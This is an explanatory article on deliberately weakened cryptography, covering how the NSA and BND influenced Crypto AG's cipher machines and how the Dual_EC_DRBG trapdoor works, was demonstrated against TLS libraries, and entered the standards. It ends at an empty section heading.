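Real machines were harder to break because they combined several registers. Crypto Museum says the H-460, Crypto AG's first electronic machine, and several of its competitors were built from a series of them. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a machine has two 20-place registers and multiplies their output bits, so the result is 1 only when both bits are 1. A codebreaker who knows both feedback rules still faces 40 unknown starting bits, or about a trillion possibilities. The simple equations no longer work, because each output bit depends on products of the unknowns, and there are 400 such products.

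But the codebreaker can take a shortcut, because this machine's output matches the first register's bit three quarters of the time. It always matches when the second register gives 1, and it matches half the time when the second register gives 0. The codebreaker can ignore the second register and try the million or so possible starting positions of the first. A wrong position matches the output about half the time, so with enough output the right one stands out. The second register is then easy to work out, because whenever the first gives 1, the output is the second register's bit. This reduces the search from a trillion possibilities to a couple of million.

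Nobody could have sold a machine this crude, because three quarters of its output would be zeros. A designer who wants a readable cipher has to hide the shortcut better. According to the Daily Herald, Jenks believed that a circuit "carefully designed by a clever crypto-mathematician" could appear to give endless random output while repeating itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Crypto Museum's *H-460* describes the machine's output as more or less predictable but doesn't mention short repeats. It also includes a request to readers for a detailed description of the cipher, so the exact shortcut remains uncertain. Even with the shortcut, the NSA had to build special machines, at considerable cost, to break ciphers of this kind.

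### The machines did not usually send their keys

The NSA weakened the algorithm in Crypto AG's machines, which at times cut months of codebreaking to seconds, but it still had to intercept the messages and break them. The Daily Herald says that the agency neither installed crude back doors nor programmed the devices to reveal their keys. Wayne Madsen wrote in a 1998 article that the machines transmitted the secret key along with the encrypted message, so that the NSA only had to extract it. This account is still common, but it is wrong for nearly all the machines.

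Crypto Museum knows of one exception, the CSE-280, a voice encryption device that the Syrian army used. The device hid the key in the synchronisation signal at the start of each transmission. West Germany's cipher authority, the ZfCh, had introduced this weakness. The Syrians discovered that the cipher was weak, and Peter Frutiger, the head of research whom Wagner later dismissed, replaced the cipher with a secure one.

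Hiding the key in every transmission is convenient for an eavesdropper but dangerous for the manufacturer, who could hardly give an innocent explanation once somebody recognised it. A weak algorithm is safer for the manufacturer because it adds nothing to the message. If a customer's mathematicians find a way to break it, the manufacturer can say that cryptography has advanced since the machine came out and offer them a better machine. Crypto AG used that defence for years.

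### Complaints and repairs

Customers first complained that the H-460 was unreliable. The Italian army ordered 280 and sent back the first 82 because changes in temperature and vibration disrupted the electronics. Crypto AG redesigned the machine with help from Siemens and released it again in 1972. By 1976 the Italians and the Egyptians had also found the weakness in its cipher and wanted an explanation. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, charmed them, and the company took the machines back and fitted a new cipher by Dave Frasier of the NSA. The NSA could still read this stronger cipher, though with much more effort.

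Each country received its own variant, which prevented customers from using knowledge of their own machine to decrypt a neighbour's traffic. This would also have made it hard for two suspicious customers to compare findings, since a flaw in one country's variant might not appear in the other's. The new cipher board was wired by hand, and Crypto Museum compares its connections to a spider web and calls them difficult to trace.

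In the autumn of 1978 the Egyptians complained about the T-450, a teleprinter device with a similar cipher. Frasier prepared a fix that left its messages readable to the NSA. Meanwhile the engineer Jürg Spörndli had made his own changes, which shut the NSA out completely. After an internal crisis the NSA prevailed, and the Egyptians received Frasier's version.

The agencies did not always get the designs they wanted. In November 1978 officials in Belgrade showed two Crypto AG employees how Yugoslavia had broken the MCC-314, a device for encrypting large volumes of traffic. Two NSA people flew to Frankfurt the next month with a suitable repair, but the company's engineers had already given the customer their own. Also in 1978, Mengia Caflisch, a newly hired engineer, developed a data encryption device called the HC-740 whose cipher the NSA could not break. The NSA quickly made a replacement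 chip that would have let it read the device's traffic, but production was too far along to stop. Crypto AG built 50 secure units, and the agencies allowed their sale because the buyers were banks.

The most serious trouble involved the HC-500 series, by then the company's leading product. Its cipher was an NSA algorithm run in software on a Motorola microprocessor. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-570* says that the cipher came in an unreadable version for NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden, and a readable one for almost everybody else. The NSA had expected it to last at least 20 years. In February 1979, less than two years after the launch, Spörndli found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it. Crypto Museum calls the attack rather theoretical, but 100 characters is less than two lines of typing, and diplomatic messages are full of set phrases.

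Crypto AG had already sold more than 1,700 of the machines. Frasier designed a repair that defeated Spörndli's attack, but it also made the NSA's work considerably harder. An engineer could install it in the portable model by replacing three memory chips. In June the Argentine navy independently discovered the weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. He was afraid that the Argentines might throw him out of an aeroplane, as the junta did with its opponents, so he immediately offered them the repair, which they accepted. According to Crypto Museum, their real aim was to be able to read their neighbours' messages, and they wanted the company to promise not to warn those neighbours.

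Caflisch broke the repaired cipher, and Kjell-Ove Widman, the mathematician who knew the secret, saw its weaknesses soon after he arrived. Widman told customers that the cipher was weak and predated him, and he promised to fix it. From 1981, new machines used his algorithm. It resisted an advanced known-plaintext attack, but the agencies could read messages encrypted with it as easily as before.

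After the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentines learned that British and American intelligence had read their communications, and Widman went to Buenos Aires. Besides Crypto AG's HC-500 machines, they had been using two insecure analogue voice scramblers, one from Crypto AG and one from the American firm Datotek. Widman blamed the scramblers and assured the Argentines that nobody had broken the HC-500. They believed him and kept buying. When Chile complained and threatened to buy from Datotek, he promised the Chileans an exclusive cipher and argued that Datotek would never get an export licence, knowing that the NSA could make sure of it.

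Several customers were competent enough to find real weaknesses, and the company then gave them machines that did better on the only test they had. They mistakenly took resistance to the attack they had found as evidence of resistance to every attack. Changing supplier did not reliably solve the problem. The Egyptians eventually went to an Austrian firm, Mils Elektronik, which the BND controlled at the time, though Crypto Museum is unsure whether the agencies managed to influence its ciphers. Saddam Hussein went further and insisted that Iraq use equipment made at home, and Crypto AG lost most of its business there.

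### Who else could read the messages

People other than its designers could also read a weakened cipher. In November 1972 the NSA refused to tell the ZfCh how to break the H-460, even though the BND by then owned half of Crypto AG. The following spring it agreed to informal discussions, provided that nobody wrote anything down. The Germans had no Cray supercomputer until 1985, but according to Crypto Museum, cleverer programming let them break as much traffic as the Americans.

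From 1976 the Germans belonged to Maximator, a secret alliance with Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* notes that its members exchanged the weakened Crypto AG algorithms. Crypto Museum says that the Dutch navy helped GCHQ read Argentine messages during the Falklands War after the NSA had refused to help. This and the Daily Herald's account of American intelligence reaching Britain could both be true, because an agency can share what it has read without explaining how it broke the cipher.

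Hostile intelligence services were also interested in the machines. Crypto Museum thinks it likely that Cuba could read at least some H-460 traffic from 1984, and in 1988 the Cubans gave their analysis and decryption software to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. According to GPDel, the Swiss noticed that year that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were trying to obtain Crypto AG machines through third parties. The H-460's weakness had no trapdoor to keep outsiders from exploiting it, so a rival needed only good mathematicians, time, and a machine or a description of one.

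### What the agencies claimed to have read

The following figures are claims by the agencies that ran the operation and wanted to show its value. Outsiders cannot count the messages. The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other.

| Date | Claim | Share of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | About 57% read | All encrypted messages that the NSA intercepted | Crypto Museum |
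| About 1980 | 82% read | Traffic from the older mechanical Hagelin machines | Crypto Museum |
| About 1980 | 50% read | Traffic from the CX-52 | Crypto Museum |
| About 1980 | 96% read | Intercepted traffic from electronic machines that the Germans and Americans had influenced | Crypto Museum |
| At times, including the 1980s | Roughly 40% came from Crypto AG machines | Foreign government messages that the NSA decoded | Daily Herald |
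| 1988 | 80–90% read, or 19,000 messages | Iran's total traffic | Crypto Museum |

The agencies estimated that without Crypto AG, the share the NSA could read in 1977 would have been 29 per cent or less instead of 57 per cent. By their figures, the company accounted for about half of what the NSA could read that year. The 29 per cent is a guess about what foreign governments would otherwise have bought, and the people who made it had an interest in a low number.

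A better comparison is with Gretag, a Swiss competitor the agencies did not control. The NSA could read about 7 per cent of the traffic from Gretag's new machines, compared with 96 per cent from the electronic machines the agencies had influenced. Gretag's customers may have been more careful, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 82 per cent for mechanical machines is much weaker evidence of deliberate weakening, because that group includes the M-209, which the Germans could break within hours during the war.

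### What the Swiss inquiries examined

Frutiger took his accusations to the federal police in 1977, through senior army officers he knew from military service. The police consulted the army's signals office, the BAUEM. In April 1979 it recommended that Switzerland obtain a suspect machine abroad and analyse it, because Frutiger had spoken of weaknesses in machines for foreign customers. The federal prosecutor and the head of the police agreed that August to pursue the plan. Arrangements with a suitable foreign state were slow, and in March 1980 the head of the police decided not to open a formal criminal investigation for the time being.

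The signals office finally got access to a suitable machine from a neighbouring country in 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor definitively refute the claim that somebody had altered the machines. GPDel reports that the office could not completely rule out manipulation because it had found one oddity, a mismatch between the circuit's logic and its description in the user documentation.

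The mismatch may have an innocent explanation. NSA representatives who visited the factory in 1970 noticed that the engineers modified machines for almost any customer who asked, so the manual may have been out of date. The office may also have chosen a secure machine and spent a year looking for a weakness it didn't have. GPDel names neither the model nor the country, but most of Switzerland's larger neighbours belonged to NATO, whose members could at first buy secure versions.

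The surviving files do not show how the police or the prosecutor responded. The signals office turned to the security of machines used in Switzerland, which left nobody free to pursue the police's question.

When the Bühler affair revived the matter in 1994, the police relied mainly on interviews, which yielded only two accounts of alleged tampering. In May the head of the police told GPDel there were also hints that the encryption came in two levels of quality. The company was in fact selling readable and unreadable versions. To confirm this, the police would have needed machines from two customers of different standing and someone able to analyse both. Crypto Museum says investigators examined machines during this period and found no evidence, but GPDel's account of the 1994 inquiry describes interviews and no technical examination.

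GPDel found no sign that politicians had obstructed the police, and judged that the police had used every means available to them in the 1990s. The most useful information was in files that Swiss foreign intelligence withheld from the police.

The Swiss did much better with their own equipment, finding weaknesses in several types of device and fixing them themselves. GPDel attributed this partly to what the intelligence service had learned about weak ciphers and to the government's ability to influence suppliers based in Switzerland. It concluded that the ability to check a device is inseparable from the ability to exploit its weaknesses. When the police asked the signals office to find a flaw, the office lacked that knowledge and was examining a single machine built for someone else.

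### What a test can establish

Spörndli showed that 100 known characters were enough to break the HC-500, which proved the cipher was weak regardless of any assurance from the NSA's designers. But the attack did not reveal who had caused the weakness or why. Frasier's repair blocked that attack, yet the NSA went on reading the messages, so it must have had another way to read them.

A failed attack is weaker evidence, and its value depends on who made the attempt. Widman's 1981 algorithm withstood the best-known kind of attack, and a competent examiner might have approved it in good faith. Weak algorithms that could pass such an examination became harder to design as more people learned cryptography. Spörndli probably made his discovery after attending a seminar by Martin Hellman, one of the American academics who had brought the subject into public debate. By the late 1980s the NSA could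 see that it was getting harder to write algorithms that would survive academic scrutiny but still let it read the messages.

Even an excellent test applies only to the machine tested. Crypto AG sold different versions under the same name, gave some countries their own variants, and could change a cipher by replacing a few chips. An examiner who analysed one of the 50 HC-740s that went to banks would have found Caflisch's cipher and rightly pronounced it secure, although the NSA already had the chip that would make the next machine's messages readable.

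## How does the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG work?

Dual_EC_DRBG calculates its output from two published constants, P and Q. The trapdoor is a secret number, d, that links them. Anyone who knows d can turn one block of output into the generator's internal state, and so predict all later output.

### Points on an elliptic curve

P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Cryptographers use only whole numbers and work modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 17, for example, 20 becomes 3 and −7 becomes 10. The pair (5, 1) is on this curve modulo 17 because 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 1² is also 1.

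Any two points on the curve can be added to give another. Brown and Gjøsteen, in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator*, describe the usual rule: draw a line through the two points, find the third place where it meets the curve, and reverse the sign of the y-coordinate there. To add a point to itself, use the tangent. Modulo a prime there is no smooth curve to draw on, but the algebra still works. If the line has slope m, the sum of (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is the point with

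x₃ = m² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = m(x₁ − x₃) − y₁.

Let Q be (5, 1). The tangent rule gives 2Q = (6, 3). The line through Q and 2Q has slope (3 − 1)/(6 − 5) = 2, so 3Q has x = 4 − 5 − 6 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, and y = 2 × (5 − 10) − 1 = −11, which is 6. Repeatedly adding Q gives 18 different points in total, from Q to 18Q. 19Q is a special "zero", and the sequence then repeats, with 20Q = Q.

| Multiples of Q | x | y |
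|---|---|---|
| 1 and 18 | 5 | 1 and 16 |
| 2 and 17 | 6 | 3 and 14 |
| 3 and 16 | 10 | 6 and 11 |
| 4 and 15 | 3 | 1 and 16 |
| 5 and 14 | 9 | 16 and 1 |
| 6 and 13 | 16 | 13 and 4 |
| 7 and 12 | 0 | 6 and 11 |
| 8 and 11 | 13 | 7 and 10 |
| 9 and 10 | 7 | 6 and 11 |

Multiplying a point by a large number is quick because it can be done by repeated doubling and some additions. For example, doubling Q three times gives 2Q, 4Q and 8Q, and adding 8Q, 4Q and Q gives 13Q. The main version of Dual_EC_DRBG uses a curve called P-256, on which the multipliers are about 256 bits long. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) multiplied points on this curve by a fixed secret number. Each multiplication used 253 doublings and 50 additions and took about 98 millionths of a second.

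Going backwards means finding the multiplier from the two points, which is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. With 19 multiples, anyone can look up the multiplier in the table. P-256 has nearly 2²⁵⁶ points, and the best known general methods need about 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any existing computer. Much of modern cryptography depends on this problem being hard.

### The generator and the number d

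The generator's internal state is a secret number, s. In its simplest form, without any optional input, it produces each block of output in two steps:

1. It multiplies P by s and takes the x-coordinate of the result as the new state.
2. It multiplies Q by the new state, takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 of its 256 bits, and outputs the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

If x(R) is the x-coordinate of a point R, then s₁ = x(s₀P), and the first output is x(s₁Q) without its first 16 bits. The next state is s₂ = x(s₁P), and so on. Checkoway and colleagues estimate that the generator is about a hundred times slower than the alternatives in the same standard, even with every known optimisation.

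In return, the design was supposed to gain security from a hard mathematical problem. An eavesdropper who reconstructs the point s₁Q from the output still can't work out s₁. But the generator multiplies both constants by the same s₁. It uses s₁Q to make the output and s₁P to make the next state. If P = dQ, then

d × (s₁Q) = s₁ × (dQ) = s₁P.

So anyone who knows d can multiply the output point by d and read the next state from the x-coordinate of the result, without having to find s₁ or solve the discrete logarithm problem.

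The small curve is enough to follow the whole attack. This time, the generator doesn't drop any bits. Suppose the designer picks Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, then publishes Q and P = 3Q = (10, 6). A user starts with the secret state 2. The generator computes 2P = 6Q = (16, 13), so the new state is 16. It then computes 16Q = (10, 11) and outputs 10.

The attacker sees only the 10, and first looks for a point with that x-coordinate. Putting x = 10 into the equation gives y² = 1,022, which leaves a remainder of 2, so y is either 6 or 11. Suppose the attacker picks (10, 6), which is the wrong point. Multiplying it by 3 gives 9Q, or (7, 6), so the attacker predicts that the next state will be 7. The user's generator computes 16P, which is 48Q. Multiples repeat every 19 steps, so this is 10Q, or (7, 11), and the state is 7, as predicted. The wrong point still gives the correct state because a point and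 its mirror image have the same x-coordinate, and they still do after both are multiplied by the same number.

From state 7 the attacker computes 7Q = (0, 6) and correctly predicts that the next output will be 0. The attacker can also predict the output after that, 16, and can continue for as long as the user adds nothing new to the state. The method only works forwards, so knowing that the state is now 7 doesn't reveal that it began at 2.

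### Filling in the missing bits

The real generator discards 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so the attacker has to try all 65,536 possible values for the missing bits. About half of the resulting numbers aren't the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. For each of the remaining 32,768 or so, the attacker finds a point with that x-coordinate, multiplies it by d to get a candidate for the next state, and calculates what the generator would output from that state.

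A little more of the real output is enough to reject nearly all the wrong candidates. Each has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching two further bytes, so an average of about 0.5 wrong candidates remain alongside the right one. *The basic back door*, a page on Project Bullrun's website, puts the requirement at 32 bytes of output, 30 from one block and two from the next. A few more bytes remove any remaining doubt. Checkoway and colleagues' code took about 3.7 seconds to run this basic search on a single processor core.

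### Why the output and the constants prove nothing

Statistical tests look for patterns in a generator's output, such as too many ones or a string that comes up too often. They cannot show whether somebody has kept d, because the generator performs the same calculations either way. Brown and Gjøsteen proved that an outsider could not feasibly distinguish the generator's points, with no bits dropped, from random points. The proof assumes that Q is random and that two mathematical problems are hard. Brown and Gjøsteen warned that somebody who knew d could recover the states at once.

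The existence of d is not evidence of bad faith, because on a curve like P-256, where the number of multiples is prime, every pair of ordinary points has such a number. In the small example, a designer who had chosen P = (13, 7) instead would have had d = 8. What matters is whether anybody knows d, and the constants don't show that.

An honest designer chooses Q at random from the points on the curve, whereas a dishonest one chooses a random number e, publishes Q = eP, and calculates d from e. For example, if P is (10, 6) and e is 13, then Q is (5, 1) and d is 3, because 3 × 13 = 39, which is 1 more than twice 19. Both methods are equally likely to produce any given point, so the same Q could have come from either designer.

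Anyone who published d would prove that they knew it, since others could check it by multiplying Q by d, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. But someone could have d without publishing it. A careless designer might choose an unusually simple d to speed up the attack, but Checkoway and colleagues point out that someone else might then discover it. A random d avoids that risk. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, the Microsoft researchers who drew public attention to the problem in 2007, were therefore careful not to accuse anyone of planting a backdoor.

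### How to choose constants that nobody has to trust

A designer could have removed the suspicion by showing how Q was generated. The designer would publish a string of text or digits, called a seed, and put it through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a fixed-length number. Nobody can pick an input to get a particular number. The result would become the x-coordinate of Q, and if no point had that x-coordinate, the designer would follow a published rule for trying again. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and check that it gave the same Q.

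Such a point is "verifiably random". The designer still picks the seed, but cannot work backwards from a convenient Q = eP to a seed that produces it. Once the hash has fixed Q, the designer, like everyone else, would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to learn d. Brown and Gjøsteen recommended choosing Q at random, "preferably verifiably at random".

This works only if the designer can't choose P freely afterwards. Otherwise the designer could generate Q honestly and then publish P = 3Q. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) quotes a patent application, first filed in January 2005, which noted that a verifiable Q needs a P that is either verifiable or fixed in advance. In the standard, P is the curve's usual base point, which leaves Q as the suspicious constant, and the standard did not explain where Q came from.

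A designer could still try many seeds and publish the one with the most useful result. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses a similar danger in the choice of curve, assuming the attacker knows of a weakness in some curves that the public doesn't know about. How much computation this takes depends on what evidence the public demands before accepting a curve. Trying more seeds helps much less in finding d, because each new Q poses a new discrete logarithm problem. Verifiable constants would therefore have prevented this trapdoor, though not every possible weakness in the design.

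### The output bias is a separate flaw

Cryptographers had already found another problem in 2006, unrelated to d. It is extreme in the small generator, whose curve has points at only nine of the seventeen possible x-coordinates, so the generator can never output 1, 2 or 4, for example.

P-256 also has points at only about half of the possible x-coordinates, with two points at each. Dropping 16 bits hides most of this unevenness because each block of output then corresponds to 65,536 possible x-coordinates, of which about 32,768 on average belong to points. But the number varies slightly from block to block, and blocks with more points come up more often.

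In *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006) generated 1.32 million blocks and counted the points behind each one. The average was 65,537, compared with 65,536 for truly random blocks. They used this difference as a simple test, guessing that a block came from the generator if it had more than 65,536 points behind it. By their calculation, the guess is right 50.08 per cent of the time for one block and 54.9 per cent when the count is averaged over 4,000 blocks. Analysing 4,000 blocks took two and a half hours on an ordinary computer.

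They called the generator insecure, because nobody should be able to tell a good generator's output from random bits, and they objected that the standard's authors had offered only an informal argument for its security. Brown and Gjøsteen, by contrast, thought the bias would do little harm to keys, but they advised against using the output directly to mask messages. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier on Security, 2007), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier also said that the bias was too small to make the generator unusable, and that the standard included an optional workaround for it.

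Anyone can measure the bias, but it reveals far less than the trapdoor does. It could also be fixed. In *Efficient Pseudorandom Generators Based on the DDH Assumption*, Farashahi, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006) proposed a modified generator and proved it secure under a standard mathematical assumption.

Outputting fewer bits per block would have helped with both flaws. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko noted that their test would become impractical if the generator output, say, 176 bits per block instead of 240, but they warned that this would not prove the generator secure. Someone who knew d would then have had to guess 80 missing bits instead of 16, multiplying the work by 2⁶⁴. Bernstein and colleagues observe that outputting far fewer bits would have closed the backdoor before anyone had publicly announced that there might be one.

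### What optional input does to the attack

The standard lets a program supply additional input with each request for random numbers, such as the time, a counter or fresh random data. The generator hashes this input and adds the result to the state bit by bit, without carrying, before the next multiplication by P. If the input is too unpredictable for an attacker to guess, even an attacker who knows d cannot predict the output of the next request.

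When the attacker can guess the input, whether the attack works depends on which version of the standard the program follows. Suppose the generator, in state s₁, has just output a block from s₁Q. In the June 2006 version, it next combines s₁ with the hashed input, h, using XOR (binary addition without carrying), and multiplies P by the result. The attacker knows s₁P but not s₁. With ordinary addition, that would be enough, because (s₁ + h)P equals s₁P + hP. But XOR flips some of the bits of s₁, and flipping a bit increases the number if the bit was 0 and decreases it if the bit was 1. A typical hash flips about 128 bits, and the attacker doesn't know which of them were 0, so there are far too many combinations to try.

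*Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, another page on Project Bullrun's website, explains how a revision of the standard removed this obstacle. The revision added a step at the end of each request that replaces s₁ with x(s₁P) before the generator accepts any new input. The attacker can calculate that state with d and then mix in each guess at the input, so guessable input only adds to the number of guesses. Even under the 2006 version, additional input gave no protection within a single request for more than 30 bytes, because the generator mixed it in only at the beginning of the request.

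NIST's official reason for the revision was to protect the most recent output if someone stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues reply that producing the output before mixing in the new input would have achieved this more simply, without making the trapdoor easier to exploit. The revision's effect on the attack is clear from the mathematics, but it is unclear whether anyone intended it.

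### The 2014 experiments on web encryption

In May 2014 Richard George, a retired technical director of the NSA's defensive directorate, said he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and show that they could recover the secrets in real life. "No one has done it yet," he said, according to Bernstein and colleagues. But Checkoway and colleagues had posted such a demonstration the month before.

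Researchers used the trapdoor to attack TLS, the protocol that encrypts web pages. At the start of a connection, the server sends some random numbers unencrypted and keeps others secret to make keys. If Dual_EC_DRBG produces both kinds, an eavesdropper who knows d can recover the generator's state from the public numbers and then calculate the secret ones. The eavesdropper can check the result by confirming that the calculated secret matches the public key the server sent.

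Outsiders could not run the attack on the official constants because they did not know d. The researchers therefore kept P, chose a random e, and replaced Q with eP, for which they knew d. They did this in four TLS libraries: RSA's BSAFE for C and for Java, Microsoft's SChannel, and OpenSSL. BSAFE and SChannel required extensive reverse engineering. OpenSSL's code was public, but its government-validated version had a bug that shut Dual_EC_DRBG down whenever a program tried to use it. The researchers fixed the bug before testing.

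They then recorded connections and broke them, mainly using a cluster with 16 AMD Opteron processors. They also estimated the average time this would take on a single four-core Intel Xeon processor.

| Library and situation | What the attacker must guess | Longest time on the cluster | Average on one Xeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits, at up to 30 starting positions | About 2 seconds | 16 seconds |
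| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes | 11 hours |
| SChannel, using an earlier connection | 32 bits | 63 minutes | 10 hours |
| SChannel, using one connection | About 34 bits | 183 minutes | 29 hours |
| Repaired OpenSSL, only the exact time unknown | 16 bits, then about a million times | About 1 second | About 2 seconds |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number also unknown | A further 15 bits | 83 minutes | 12 hours |

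Small programming decisions account for most of the differences. BSAFE for C sends 60 consecutive bytes of the generator's output in public, so the attacker always has a complete block and part of another. The Java version sends only 28 bytes, so the attacker has to guess 32 bits of the x-coordinate. SChannel creates its secret key before it generates the 28 bytes it sends, so the attacker has to start from an earlier connection or from another number that SChannel has partly overwritten.

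OpenSSL was the only one of the four libraries to use additional input, made up of the time, a counter and the number of the running process. The time in seconds is public, and an attacker may know or be able to guess the rest. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles the 83 minutes in the last row, so a server that has been running for a long time could be much harder to attack. This was the best protection of the four, but it depended on the attacker not knowing details that nobody had designed to be secret.

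The researchers estimated that the electricity for a typical attack, except on OpenSSL, would cost between $0.00001 and $1. With about 100,000 processors, an agency could have broken a BSAFE or SChannel connection in under a second. It could also have recorded traffic and decrypted it years later. For some kinds of server, breaking one connection also revealed the long-term key the server uses to prove its identity, which would let the attacker impersonate it.

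BSAFE for Java also contained code for Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that makes each side send more random data unencrypted, but it was switched off in the version tested. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that Extended Random would reduce the computation needed to attack a library that sends 28 bytes by a factor of about 65,000. It would also make attacks possible on two larger versions of Dual_EC_DRBG, whose blocks are too long to reconstruct from 28 bytes.

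These experiments show what someone holding d could do, but not whether anyone held the d for the official constants or how much traffic was at risk. Only the BSAFE libraries used Dual_EC_DRBG by default. In the other two, somebody had to select it. In a scan of the internet, 21.8 million servers responded, and the researchers found the mark that identifies BSAFE for Java on 720 of them. The C version leaves no such mark by default, so the number of servers whose traffic an attacker with d could have read remains unknown.

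## How did Dual_EC_DRBG become a standard, and what is known of the NSA's part?

The NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG to a draft American banking standard. From there it went into an international standard in 2005 and a US government standard in 2006. NIST has said much more than the NSA about how this happened. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and one of the government standard's two named authors, gave the fullest inside account in presentations after the leaks of 2013. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes outside experts' individual opinions and the minutes of a meeting at which NIST explained what had gone wrong.

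### One draft, three standards

NIST wanted new generators because it had approved only a few, and those had known design weaknesses, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). X9, a financial industry committee that writes standards for the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), had been working on the problem since about 1998 in a project called X9.82. Kelsey recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the project made very little progress early on. He joined in 2003, and the project eventually became mainly a government effort by NIST and the NSA, with some help from CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Dual_EC_DRBG entered the draft in 2003.

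The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had a well-advanced draft, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. Bernstein and colleagues found that most of the 150 or so comments were minor corrections. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It called the draft underdeveloped and attached a 153-page replacement based on X9.82, although it admitted that X9.82 was unfinished. ISO agreed, and its 2005 standard included Dual_EC_DRBG. The replacement contained the same P and Q that NIST later published, so the NSA had settled on the constants by the summer of 2003.

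NIST started its own version, Special Publication 800-90, in 2005. Kelsey explained that X9 was slow and that the public could not see its documents, which made it hard to get comments from academics. NIST published a draft on 16 December 2005 with essentially the same text as X9.82, allowed six and a half weeks for comments, and issued the standard in June 2006. ANSI did not approve the final version of X9.82's section on generators until 2007.

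NIST contributed two of the four generators in its standard, and the NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG and Hash_DRBG, which NIST modified extensively. NIST's staff concentrated on the generators built from ciphers and hash functions because they understood those best, and nobody at NIST specialised in elliptic curves at the time. In an internal draft, Kelsey wrote that the section on generators like Dual_EC_DRBG had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys", among others. After a passage recommending the generator for very conservative systems, he added that he was "really blowing smoke here".

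The published standard named only Kelsey and his NIST colleague Elaine Barker as authors and listed the NSA's co-authors in the acknowledgements. Kelsey later conceded in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that this practice made it hard for readers to know whether the NSA had been involved. Buchanan's description of the NSA as "sole editor" does not fit this history very well, because NIST provided the editor for the X9 text and wrote much of its own version. The description may refer to the ISO standard.

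### What NIST asked about Q

On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who worked for the security company Entrust and had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that July. He asked whether Johnson knew where Q came from. Johnson answered within half an hour that P was the curve's usual base point and that Q was "in essence" the public key for some random private key.

A private key here is a secret multiplier, so the method Johnson described gives the designer d. Johnson added that Q could instead have been generated like a standard base point, which would have made d much harder to learn. But he wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

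Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, which held patents on elliptic-curve cryptography, had also worked out the attack by 21 January 2005, when they first filed for a patent on ways to exploit the trapdoor and ways to avoid it. They took part in the X9 discussions but apparently did not report the attack there. According to Project Bullrun, the filing history shows that the NSA knew of the trapdoor by 2005. By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the X9 committee about the attack that year.

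The NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices that used these points to remain eligible for government validation, and it said that other users could reasonably generate their own. Steve Lipner, a Microsoft security manager and one of the outside experts of 2014, said the NSA's statement might be literally true, but he saw no clear justification for the secrecy because the agency could have generated the points by a secure method that it could make public.

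The committee did not think the trapdoor was a real threat. Kelsey wrote that the obvious solution would have been to generate new, verifiably random points and make them standard, but at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. NIST told the outside experts that the Defense Department was also using the generator and that NIST had thought a backdoor unlikely. By then NIST accepted that it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have a trapdoor, instead of asking whether there was one.

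### Why users kept the published points

As a compromise, X9 and NIST let users generate their own points. An appendix to SP 800-90 required these to be verifiably random, but advised using the published points "to avoid using potentially weak points". The document did not explain what the creator of the published points might be able to do with them. A careful engineer who followed this advice would have thought that generating new points was the risky option.

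The rules for validation also favoured the published points. Federal agencies have to follow NIST's standards, so companies that want their business submit products to accredited laboratories for testing against them. For Dual_EC_DRBG, the laboratories' tests covered only the published points. The X9 draft of June 2004 already contained this restriction, and the committee left it unchanged when it added the option of using other points.

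Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer among the outside experts, noted that a company that wanted additional points approved would probably have faced a delay. NIST knew of no company that had asked, although a laboratory might not have told NIST about such a request. Kelsey said in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had generated alternative points.

Preneel also rejected the NSA's argument about protecting existing investment. Two computers that exchange encrypted messages do not need to use the same random-number generator, let alone the same P and Q. NIST could have approved new points for new products without breaking existing products or revoking their certification. Bernstein and colleagues likewise argue that NIST could have recommended a new Q and kept the NSA's Q as an option.

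Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who also took part in the 2014 review, warned that letting vendors choose their own points was also risky, because a vendor, or a malicious insider at one, could choose points with a trapdoor. He would have preferred to pass the output through a one-way function (a calculation that nobody can practically reverse), which would have blocked the attack for any choice of points.

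### The warnings of 2006 and 2007

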